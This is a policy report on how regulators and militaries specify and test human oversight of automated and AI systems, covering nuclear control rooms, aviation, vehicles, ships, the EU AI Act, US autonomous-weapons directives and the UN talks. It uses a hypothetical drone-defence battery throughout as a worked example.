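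### Nuclear control rooms

When a company applies to build or run a reactor in the United States, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) review how it has designed the operators' work. They use the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711), last revised in 2012. The document is guidance, not law, so applicants can propose other methods.

Under NUREG-0711, the applicant decides how far to automate each function but must give a technical reason. The document has five levels of automation: manual control, shared operation, operation by consent (the machine acts when a person directs it to), operation by exception (the machine acts alone except in predefined circumstances) and fully automatic control. A very short response time is a good reason to automate. If a pump failure requires action within seconds, for example, operators will probably not notice it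 in time. Good reasons to leave a function to people include the need for human judgement and the need to keep them involved enough to understand the situation if they have to take over.

When assessing workload, applicants must also count monitoring of automatic systems and consider all of a person's functions together. The battery's approval design would fail this assessment because one reviewer cannot answer 6.9 flags a minute.

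The most demanding part is integrated system validation, in which crews operate the finished design in a realistic simulator. It has strict rules:

- The participants represent the people who will run the plant, so they are licensed operators and not trainers or engineers. The applicant may not pick its best crews, its own designers or anyone who took part in earlier evaluations.
- The tests cover minimum, normal and maximum staffing.
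- The testers had no part in the design, though they may work for the same company.
- The applicant states the acceptable result for each measure and the basis for it. The measures include the plant's behaviour, the crew's errors, their situation awareness and their workload.
- If a crew fails a pass/fail measure, the applicant must resolve the problem before the design is accepted, and normally shows that the solution works by repeating the kind of test that exposed it.

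Applicants must also test the assumptions about operators in their risk calculations. A similar test might have exposed Boeing's mistaken assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS, if the scenario had included the alarms that accompanied the fault.

NUREG-0711 has no universal pass mark. An applicant can base its criteria on an engineering requirement, the performance of existing systems or expert judgement alone, and NRC staff review the choice. Small samples are another weakness. If eight crews took part and all passed, the result would show only that at least 69% of such crews would pass, with 95% confidence. The NRC also recognises that a simulator may leave out the conflict between safety and production that real crews face.

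The latest edition of the NRC's guidelines on control-room displays, by O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues (2026), still refers to the guide for detailed review procedures. But the guide was written with large water-cooled reactors in mind, and in 2026 the NRC finalised a set of rules for newer designs, called Part 53. These rules require applicants for an operating licence to analyse function allocation and provide a staffing plan.

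Reviews under Part 53 can be narrower. Some new reactors may need few operators or none, so NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) lets staff concentrate on the human actions that matter most to safety and screen out other activities. Morrow and Hughes Green, who work on human factors at the NRC, explain in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* (2026) that highly automated designs, remote operation and new staffing models will get closer attention.

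A lighter review of the operators makes sense for a reactor that stays safe whatever they do. But this lighter review depends on the claim that the plant does not need them, so that claim needs particularly strong evidence.

### Aircraft

European aviation has no comparable rules for AI yet. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) sorts AI into four levels:

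| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision |
| 1 | Supports a person's information gathering, analysis or decision |
| 2 | Takes decisions or actions automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with limited or no human intervention in real time |

The battery's approval design would probably be at level 1 and its veto design at level 2. These levels describe the person's position but not whether the person can do the job. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations.

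In November 2025 EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, in response to the part of the EU AI Act that includes the duty of human oversight. The proposal covers levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned a second one in 2026 to apply the framework to particular fields of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA says it also invited comments in June 2026 on new guidance that extends to level 3, where the user may be remote or absent. In September 2026 all of this was still guidance or a proposal.

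EASA suggests matching the evidence required for an AI tool to how far people rely on it, and a tool might need no formal qualification if its outputs were "fully and independently verified". This is reasonable if the verification is a calculation by a separate method. But research on complacency suggests that a tired engineer who has seen the tool get a thousand answers right would miss many errors. Even the battery's attentive reviewer passes 30% of wrong flags. A human check should therefore count as verification only after someone has measured how many errors it catches.

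### Road vehicles

The best-known levels of automation for cars come from J3016, a standard by the engineering association SAE International. Up to level 2, the driver must supervise constantly, even if the car steers and brakes. At level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, but the driver must take over when prompted. At level 4, the car can handle its own failures within a defined area or set of conditions, and at level 5 it can handle them wherever a person could drive.

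J3016 is a vocabulary. Manufacturers choose the level for their own systems, and the standard does not require anyone to test whether drivers can perform the role required of them at that level. A level 2 driver must watch a reliable machine for rare faults, which Bainbridge thought people could not do for long.

Some vehicle rules set numerical requirements. UN Regulation No. 157, which countries adopted in 2020 for cars with level 3 automated lane keeping, requires the car to monitor whether the driver is available. The car must detect at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the past 30 seconds. After requesting a takeover, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. An inspector can test whether a car meets both requirements. Meeting them does not prove that a driver who has been watching a film can understand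 the traffic in ten seconds, but researchers can test that claim.

On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as common safety requirements with a shared validation method. The rules are split into two regulations because countries belong to different vehicle treaties.

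Manufacturers must run a safety management system and write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The evidence comes from simulations, test tracks and real roads, and manufacturers must keep monitoring vehicles after they sell them (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)). According to minutes from March 2026, also published by GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts rely on these methods more than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm note, likewise found no single performance threshold in the draft.

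A safety case can cover dangers that standard tests leave out, which is useful because traffic situations vary endlessly. But its quality depends on whether the authority reviewing it has the skill and time to find its weak points. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the UN regulations but called them a beginning, not a "definitive validation of this technology" (FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*).

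### Ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a voluntary safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) sets out a plan to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. According to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026), the voluntary code applies to ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. It excludes warships.

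The code's full text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). One of the code's objectives is to require human oversight and control. It divides control into the same four stages that Parasuraman and colleagues used, from acquiring information to acting.

The company seeking approval describes how it will operate the ship. The country where the ship is registered, or an organisation it recognises, then inspects the ship and issues a certificate with a summary of how tasks are allocated. Inspectors return every year, and should also return after a software change that could affect the system's compatibility, security or stability.

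The code uses the level of safety expected of a conventional ship as its benchmark. This is a sensible aim but hard to measure, because a new type of ship has no accident record and its accidents may differ from those of a crewed ship.

A remote control centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates, so an inspector could approve every ship individually and overlook the operator's total workload. If each ship needs ten minutes of one operator's attention an hour, four ships would keep the operator busy 67% of the time. A fifth would raise that to 83%, above the 70% rule of thumb. The centre's certificate has to list its operational restrictions, which could include a limit on the number of ships per operator.

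The ship's master always keeps overall responsibility, even when ashore. If the connection fails, a master ashore is still responsible but cannot act. The code addresses this with a predefined fallback state, which the ship enters when it can no longer operate within its approved limits. Whether the master deserves blame for what happens next should depend on who chose that state and who tested it.

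### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers many fields at once. Article 14 deals with human oversight of high-risk systems, which include those used for purposes such as hiring, policing and running power supplies, and those that serve as safety components in certain products. Its first three paragraphs set the general duty:

1. Providers, the companies that develop the systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.
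2. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse.
3. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider builds them into the system, identifies measures for the organisation that uses it (the deployer), or does both.

The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

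| Clause | What overseers must be able to do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | How anyone tests their understanding |
| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much (automation bias) | Whether awareness changes what they do |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | How often they must be right |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | How much time they must have |
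| (e) | Intervene, or stop it safely with a button or similar procedure | What to do if stopping is dangerous |

The clause on automation bias is unusual because it writes a psychological finding into law. However, making people aware of the bias is among the weaker remedies. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that simple instructions do not prevent it. Under a lenient reading, a provider could comply with the clause by adding a paragraph to the manual.

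A stop button is most useful against a persistent fault, such as a classifier that has begun to flag every goose. It does little about a single wrong answer that the overseer has not noticed. The system also needs a safe state to stop in. A car on a motorway may not have one, and a battery that stops during a raid leaves its base undefended.

The fifth paragraph covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a wanted person's face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. As with the battery's two reviewers, the second check catches far fewer errors if both people tend to make the same mistakes.

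The word "separately" is therefore important, but the Act's preamble suggests that a system log of each person's verification could be enough. A log can record two clicks without showing that the second checker reached an independent judgement. EU or national law can also waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, fields that include many of the most likely users.

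The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so Article 14 would not cover the battery. If the police borrowed the battery's classifier to protect a football match, the exemption would not apply to that use. For aircraft, cars and ships' equipment, the EU plans to apply such requirements through the rules for each sector, so EASA is drafting its own rules for aviation.

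Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### The standards behind Article 14

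European laws often state a general aim and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards. Once the European Commission has published a reference to such a standard, a provider who follows it is legally presumed to meet the part of the law that the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the AI Act, including prEN 18229-1, a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. They missed an original deadline of April 2025, and in October 2025 they said they would speed up the work to have the main standards available by the end of 2026.

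The content of these standards matters because most providers of high-risk systems for the listed uses will assess their own compliance. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, where a provider that does not fully apply harmonised standards needs an outside body to assess its system. National authorities can investigate any high-risk system once it is on the market.

Two international documents cover similar ground, but neither gives a provider that legal presumption. ISO/IEC TS 8200, published in 2024, concerns controllability, meaning that a person or another external agent can intervene in how the system works. It covers whether the controller can observe the system's state, how control passes from machine to person, the time and resources that transfer takes, and how to test these. It is a technical specification, which standards bodies use when a subject is still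 developing. It offers a framework for testing, but those who apply it have to choose the limits for their own system, such as how many seconds a transfer of control may take in the case of the battery.

ISO/IEC 42105, which was still a draft in 2025, gives guidance on human oversight of AI systems. Such guidance can help an organisation assign roles and plan training, but it contains recommendations, not requirements, so an inspector cannot fail a system for not following it.

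### Can a duty of oversight do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green argued that such policies can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms, in areas such as criminal justice and welfare, and found that they expected people to catch errors and exercise discretion. Research suggests that people often cannot do this when an algorithm advises them.

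Green's more serious objection is that a duty of oversight can make a flawed system look acceptable. An agency that could not defend an algorithm on its merits can promise that an official will review every result. If the official then misses an error, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. Michigan's fraud system shows how many errors can get past such a review.

The argument depends on what would happen without the duty. If the agency would abandon the algorithm, the duty does harm by giving it an excuse to continue. If the agency would use the algorithm anyway, even a weak reviewer may prevent some mistakes. Human review may also serve purposes other than accuracy, such as giving people a hearing before they lose a benefit. Green's survey cannot show which of these situations is more common, because it examines the policies and existing research and does not compare agencies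 with and without oversight.

Green would require an agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and that experiments support its plan for human oversight. The public would then have to review and approve this justification before the agency could adopt the system. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier make the narrower suggestion that the harmonised standards refer to current research. They doubt that making overseers aware of automation bias is enough, since system design and working conditions also cause it.

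Requiring evidence answers the objection that a human reviewer is only an excuse, because an agency would have to admit it if its reviewers caught few errors. But agencies could choose easy tests, and students in a laboratory may behave differently from officials with a backlog. A small town may lack the money and expertise to run experiments. The vendor could supply some evidence, but it would have an interest in a favorable result.

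### What the nuclear review adds

The nuclear industry has long had to produce evidence of this kind. The table applies the four questions to each set of rules.

| Rules | Who decides the level of human control | What someone must measure | Pass mark | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear control rooms | The applicant, with reasons | How real crews perform in a simulator | The applicant's own, open to challenge | NRC staff |
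| AI in European aviation (proposed) | The applicant | Evidence in proportion to the risk | No general figure | Aviation authorities |
| UN rules for driverless vehicles | The manufacturer | Results from simulation, track and road | No single figure | Usually national authorities |
| IMO code for autonomous ships (voluntary) | The company seeking approval | How the ship's functions and remote links work | The safety expected of a conventional ship | The country of registration or a body it recognises |
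| Article 14 of the AI Act | The provider, within a general duty | Nothing specific about the overseers | "Effectively", with no figure | Usually the provider |

Suppose a power company protected a plant with a version of the battery that jams drones instead of shooting them, and the law classed the system as high-risk. In a review like the NRC's, the company might state beforehand that its minimum staffing, one reviewer, must answer 95% of flags in time during a raid. If ordinary reviewers then managed only 58% in a simulator, the company would have to add staff or change the design, and repeat the test before anyone accepted the system.

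Under Article 14, the provider could supply an accurate manual, a warning about automation bias, a button to reject each flag and a switch to stop the jammer. It could then declare that people can oversee the system effectively. An authority might disagree, with good reason, but the article contains no agreed test to settle the dispute.

Article 9 of the Act offers a way to close this gap. It requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they define in advance. A harmonised standard could apply this testing to the system and its overseers together, for example by requiring providers to report what share of planted errors trained overseers catch at a stated workload.

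A full simulator would be excessive for a program that sorts job applications. The AI Act will cover far more products than the small number of reactor designs the NRC reviews, and many of them are much less dangerous. A basic test can be short. At 15 seconds each, a reviewer can judge 50 planted errors in less than 13 minutes, although the tester also has to mix in correct cases so that reviewers cannot simply reject everything. The provider would probably run this test with well-trained people in good conditions, so each deployer would have to repeat it with its own staff on a busy day.

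## Military rules and proposals for an international standard

If an army uses the battery to shoot down drones, nobody can demand such a test under the AI Act, which does not cover military systems. The army decides how much human control the battery needs, within national policy and the law of war.

### The American directive

The United States has one of the most detailed public policies, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The directive requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the omission was deliberate because the right level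 depends on where a weapon operates. The directive also does not require a human in the loop. That phrase is absent from the 2023 text, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that it never appeared in the earlier policy either.

The directive defines weapons by what the operator does:

- A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
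- An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.
- An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. Before development, they check that the design allows enough human judgement and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target. They also check that the weapon will stop or ask for instructions if it can't finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. Before it enters service, they look for a demonstration that its screens, training and doctrine let people exercise that judgement. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

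All semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review. So are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only equipment and not people, and autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, mines or systems that are not weapons.

Both versions of the battery would therefore be exempt from senior review. The approval design is semi-autonomous because a person decides on each target, and the veto design is an operator-supervised defence of a base. Both would still need realistic testing, operator training and a legal review, and officials would have to document why the battery was exempt. But the three officials who carry out senior reviews would not consider whether one reviewer can keep up with a raid.

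The veto design's exemption is open to challenge because the supervisor reaches little more than half of the flags in a raid. The directive requires that the operator of an exempt system be able to intervene before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", but it does not quantify unacceptable damage.

If a person approved attacks across a whole area in advance, such as the northern sector for ten minutes, the battery would still be autonomous under the directive, which does not accept a general class of targets as a specific group. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks and the formation scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then find and attack the tanks one by one.

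The directive makes one official responsible for overseeing research priorities that include minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it does not set those thresholds. Under the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", not to the lowest possible level. That is sensible, since a weapon that never fires is useless, but someone still has to choose the acceptable level. In the nuclear industry an outside regulator can challenge such a choice, whereas here the people who make it and the people who check it all work for the same department.

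### An order to revise the directive

President Trump ordered an update on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department, which the administration calls the Department of War, 90 days to issue it and requires annual reviews. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to have been public by late November, although the department may have issued one without publishing it. The 2023 text therefore remains the best public guide to the policy.

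The update must fit a policy of adopting AI faster while keeping it reliable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it as needed. A battery that fired without approval could meet that definition if someone watched the results and adjusted the classifier afterwards.

The memorandum also leaves less room for control from outside the armed forces. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that it places accountability in the military chain of command and not with external regulators. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts that earlier in 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon took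 coercive action against it. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system that troops depend on. A government has good reason not to let a supplier switch off a weapon during a war, but this requirement also removes one of the few checks that did not depend on the armed forces.

Doctrine is moving in the same direction. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting guidance that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. A new chapter foresees a move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The guidance also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. A Pentagon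 official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both can be accurate, because the official described current practice and the chapter concerns the future.

A September 2026 order directly affects systems like the battery. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of getting the necessary information. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. The order doesn't change the rules on operational use, and slow approvals do lead to deaths if drones are already attacking a base.

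People may wrongly treat a new location as the same use. At the battery's first base, one track in five is hostile and 83% of flags are correct. At a base beside a busy airport, perhaps only one track in 50 is hostile. With the same classifier, 28% of flags would be correct, so the reviewer would have to refuse most of them. Reviewers at the first base have no practice at refusing most flags, and a safety review that carried over their results would miss the problem. Officials should therefore count a large change in the mix of traffic as a material change.

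### British, NATO and nuclear policy

British policy is as flexible as American policy. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2022, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This does not require someone to approve every shot, because people can be involved by setting limits before launch. A 2024 directive, JSP 936, tells British defence teams how to manage the ethical and safety risks of AI, but it sets no general minimum for review time or errors caught.

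NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. They include "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Each ally applies the principles itself, so two allies could run identical batteries side by side and both claim to comply, even if one battery fires only after a human approves and the other fires unless a human vetoes it.

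Governments have made firmer statements about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to maintain human control of, and involvement in, all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

The 2022 wording is broader because it covers the information used to make the decision as well as the decision itself. In the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, people kept control of the decision throughout, but the information they received was wrong. A promise about the decision alone would allow a fully automatic system to warn a president that missiles were on their way. Even the 2022 pledge might be satisfied by one tired officer watching one data feed. Neither statement specifies how long the leader should have to decide,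 or requires a second source of evidence that does not share the first one's faults.

### Proposals that specify a level

Several scholars have tried to define human control more exactly. In a 2016 chapter, the robotics researcher Noel Sharkey, who campaigns against autonomous weapons, ranked it in five levels. A system that needs a person's approval before it acts is at level 3 on his scale and level 5 on the older ten-point scale for automation.

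| Level | Division of work | Sharkey's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program suggests several targets and a person chooses | Acceptable under strict conditions |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable because of automation bias |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Unacceptable |
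| 5 | A program selects and attacks with no person involved | Unacceptable |

His level 2 requires the person to be fully aware of the target area at the time of the attack and able to respond to changes. The person must also have time to consider the target's importance and the likely effects of the attack, and a way to abort it quickly.

The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini use a similar scale but let the required level vary. They want the person to catch the machine's errors, answer for the attack, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decision. Strict control is their default, but states could agree on exceptions based on the weapon, the target and the setting. Supervision with a veto might be enough for a system that protects a fixed site against missiles, but not for one that searches a town for fighters. The battery's veto design could therefore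 qualify for an exception, although nearby civil aircraft would count against it.

A 2020 study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed limits on autonomous weapons, such as the types of target and the area and duration of an attack. It also proposed controlling the surroundings, for example by keeping civilians out, and requiring people to supervise the weapon and intervene. In 2021 the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people. It proposed limits like those in the 2020 study for all other autonomous weapons, including limits on the number of attacks.

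In 2022 the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik proposed a five-part test for the person who decides to use a weapon. That person must know how the weapon behaves and what is in the area (awareness), configure it for the task (weaponeering), and limit where and when it operates (context control). They must then be able to predict its effects (prediction) and answer for the decision (accountability). If the prediction is too uncertain, they can change the settings or tighten the limits and predict again. A battery commander who has not heard that the latest software mistakes a new civilian drone for a threat would fail on awareness, however attentive the reviewer is. Kwik's test exposes gaps like this well, but someone still has to decide how certain a prediction must be.

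### Two proposals applied to the battery

Sharkey's levels and the Red Cross limits lead to very different decisions about the battery.

| Version of the battery | Sharkey's levels | Red Cross limits |
|---|---|---|
| Approval design | Level 3, rejected | Not an autonomous weapon, so the limits do not apply |
| Veto design, active at all times and in all sectors | Level 4, rejected | Rejected for lack of limits |
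| Veto design, only in raids and in a sector closed to civil aircraft | Level 4, rejected | Probably acceptable with a working stop switch |
| Reviewer chooses from a list of suspicious tracks | Level 2, acceptable under his conditions | Not an autonomous weapon, so the limits do not apply |

Under Sharkey's scheme, the base would have to replace the approve button with a list from which reviewers pick targets themselves. If full awareness of the target area means examining every track, not just the suspicious ones, each minute of a raid would create 450 seconds of review work. The base would need 11 reviewers to keep each one below the 70% limit, and filling 11 posts around the clock takes about 46 people, which few bases could spare.

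The Red Cross limits are far less burdensome and may prevent more harm. On the earlier assumptions, an unattended battery in a raid reaches a 1% chance of firing on a crewed aircraft after about 8 minutes. A supervisor with a veto extends this to about 14 minutes by stopping some of the wrong shots. If closing the sector to civil traffic cuts the share of crewed aircraft among harmless objects to a tenth of its earlier value, the time rises to about 84 minutes even without the supervisor. Closing the airspace would thus improve safety much more than the supervisor's veto, provided that pilots know about the closure and obey it, which the pilot of an aircraft in distress may not do.

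But the Red Cross limits are less strict than Sharkey's proposal on the approval design. They do not apply to it because a person formally decides on each target, yet research on complacency gives good reason to doubt that the person always makes a real decision. If a reviewer approves every flag, the approval design works in practice as an autonomous weapon. The two proposals could be combined by limiting area and time for every version of the battery and requiring a minimum score on planted errors wherever a rule relies on a person's approval.

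### The case for binding rules

Supporters of a treaty doubt that countries will follow their national policies under pressure. Just Security gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Because that restraint is partly procedural, an army losing a war could drop it much faster than it could redesign a drone.

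A government can also rewrite its own policy at any time. Human Rights Watch (2023) credited the Pentagon with taking the subject seriously but called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Since then, the order to update the directive, the revised targeting guidance and the faster counter-drone reviews have all favoured speed. These steps support the campaigners' claim that a policy offers weak protection against a change of priorities, though none of them proves that people have lost control of American weapons.

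In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, published in November 2026, Human Rights Watch and two other organisations urged states to act before autonomous weapons become entrenched in military practice. Armed forces that have trained and organised themselves around a weapon will be reluctant to give it up. The UN human rights office is also concerned, according to the Turkish outlet A News, that armed groups and criminals could increasingly obtain autonomous weapons that target people. A treaty would not bind them, but it might slow the production and export of the weapons they want.

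States can also abandon binding rules. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines because they feared a Russian attack. But leaving a treaty takes months, requires formal notice and causes public argument, whereas a defence ministry can change its doctrine without telling anyone.

### The case against them

Opponents reply that a second rule would add little because commanders' duties under the law of war, including the duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians, already apply whether or not a weapon selects its own targets. Many states also review the legality of new weapons before using them. On this view, using a battery near an airport is already unlawful if it cannot tell helicopters from attack drones well enough.

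These duties concern results and precautions but set no definite requirements for the person at the screen. Two lawyers could agree on the law and disagree about whether 15 seconds of review is a feasible precaution. Existing law may be sufficient in principle but too general to guide an engineer's design.

Another objection is that no single level of control can suit every weapon. A gun that stops incoming missiles needs to react within seconds, while a planned strike on a building can wait for hours of review. A treaty that required a person to approve every shot would ban such guns or tempt armies to add an approval button that gives the operator no real control. This is a strong argument against applying Sharkey's scheme to every weapon, but not against the other proposals. Amoroso and Tamburrini vary the level of control with the circumstances, and the Red Cross would allow a supervised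 defensive weapon within limits.

Some opponents of real-time control think people control weapons better through command. In a 2023 paper, the philosopher Kate Devitt developed the idea of "meaningful human command". She modelled it on the advance care directive, in which patients decide what doctors may do if the patients later cannot answer for themselves. A commander would write an "advance control directive" that sets out what a weapon may do in situations too fast or too long for anyone to supervise. People would then exercise control by planning, testing and certifying the system, and someone who has had time to think would sign off.

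An advance directive suits the battery because a commander can consider the airport's timetable the day before, which no reviewer can do in 40 seconds, and because the signed directive would name the person who answers for the result. But it covers only what its author foresaw. If the classifier starts to flag half of all harmless objects, the battery will carry out the commander's plan but treat many of them as hostile. The directive would need conditions for stopping, such as a limit on the share of tracks the classifier flags, and someone with the time and authority to act on them.

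The most direct objection is military necessity, since a drone that needs permission to attack becomes useless when jamming cuts its link to the operator. According to Just Security, Ukrainian intelligence has reported that a Russian drone, the V2U, can choose and attack targets without contacting an operator. A state that gives up such weapons while its enemy keeps them may lose battles. That is a serious reason to refuse a broad ban, but a weaker reason to refuse limits on targets and areas, because those limits can be built into the weapon and still apply when the link is down.

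### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

Their expert group agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019, one of which was "Human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". Responsibility is weaker than control, because a commander can answer for a weapon that nobody was able to stop. The group's drafts in 2025 went further and referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A commander exercises judgement by deciding to switch the battery on, while control suggests that someone can still affect what it does next. The term "context-appropriate" lets each state decide how much of either is appropriate.

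In 2026 the expert group reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument without settling whether it would be legally binding. In October a committee of the UN General Assembly approved a resolution, backed by 163 states, calling for negotiations on an instrument. The General Assembly can adopt resolutions without consensus, but they do not oblige the parties to the convention to negotiate.

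The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 for a review conference, which is held every five years. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to the Afghan news agency Khaama Press, which relayed a Reuters report.

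The talks ended in a compromise on 21 November. The expert group has a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to work on an instrument about how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures, and is to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028. The parties agreed on the word "develop" because some delegations had objected to "negotiate", as the conference's Swiss president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

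The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one and called the result a missed opportunity, according to another A News report. Both descriptions are fair, since the parties had never before agreed to draw up an instrument on these weapons, but any state that opposed binding rules in 2026 can oppose them again in 2028.

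Accounts of national positions differ. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian article based on a Guardian report, describes Russia as the main obstacle and the American delegates as reluctant but willing to look for a compromise. It reports that European and NATO states, China and Iran supported a new protocol or were open to one. Yet it also lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, so states that are open to a protocol evidently do not all insist on a binding one now.

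States that support a ban may also want very different bans. In a 2022 working paper, China called weapons "unacceptable" only if they had a set of extreme features, including that nobody can stop them once they start. The battery has a power switch, so a treaty using that definition would not restrict even its veto design.

If the convention fails, supporters could move the talks to the General Assembly or negotiate among themselves, as states did for the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. Such a treaty could be stricter because opponents could not veto the text, but the countries that matter most might never join. A modest instrument with shared tests could change more in those countries than a strict one they reject.

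### Could anyone check compliance?

An inspector can count missiles, but the battery's two designs differ by only a few lines of software. An army could show an inspector the approval design and install the veto design later that day, with no visible change to the radar, the gun or the screen. Even if the army kept the approval design, the inspector could not tell from the button whether the person pressing it looks at the track.

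In a 2013 paper, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep a sealed record of each use of force, with evidence that a person had authorised it. The army would compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record, and deposit it with an outside body. The hash reveals nothing about the weapon. If a use of force later came under suspicion, the army would open the record, and inspectors could check that it matched the hash.

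Inspectors could also examine a random sample of records. If 5% of the battery's shots lacked a valid approval, a sample of 59 records would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors would also have to compare the number of records with the amount of ammunition used, because an army could omit records of shots it wanted to hide.

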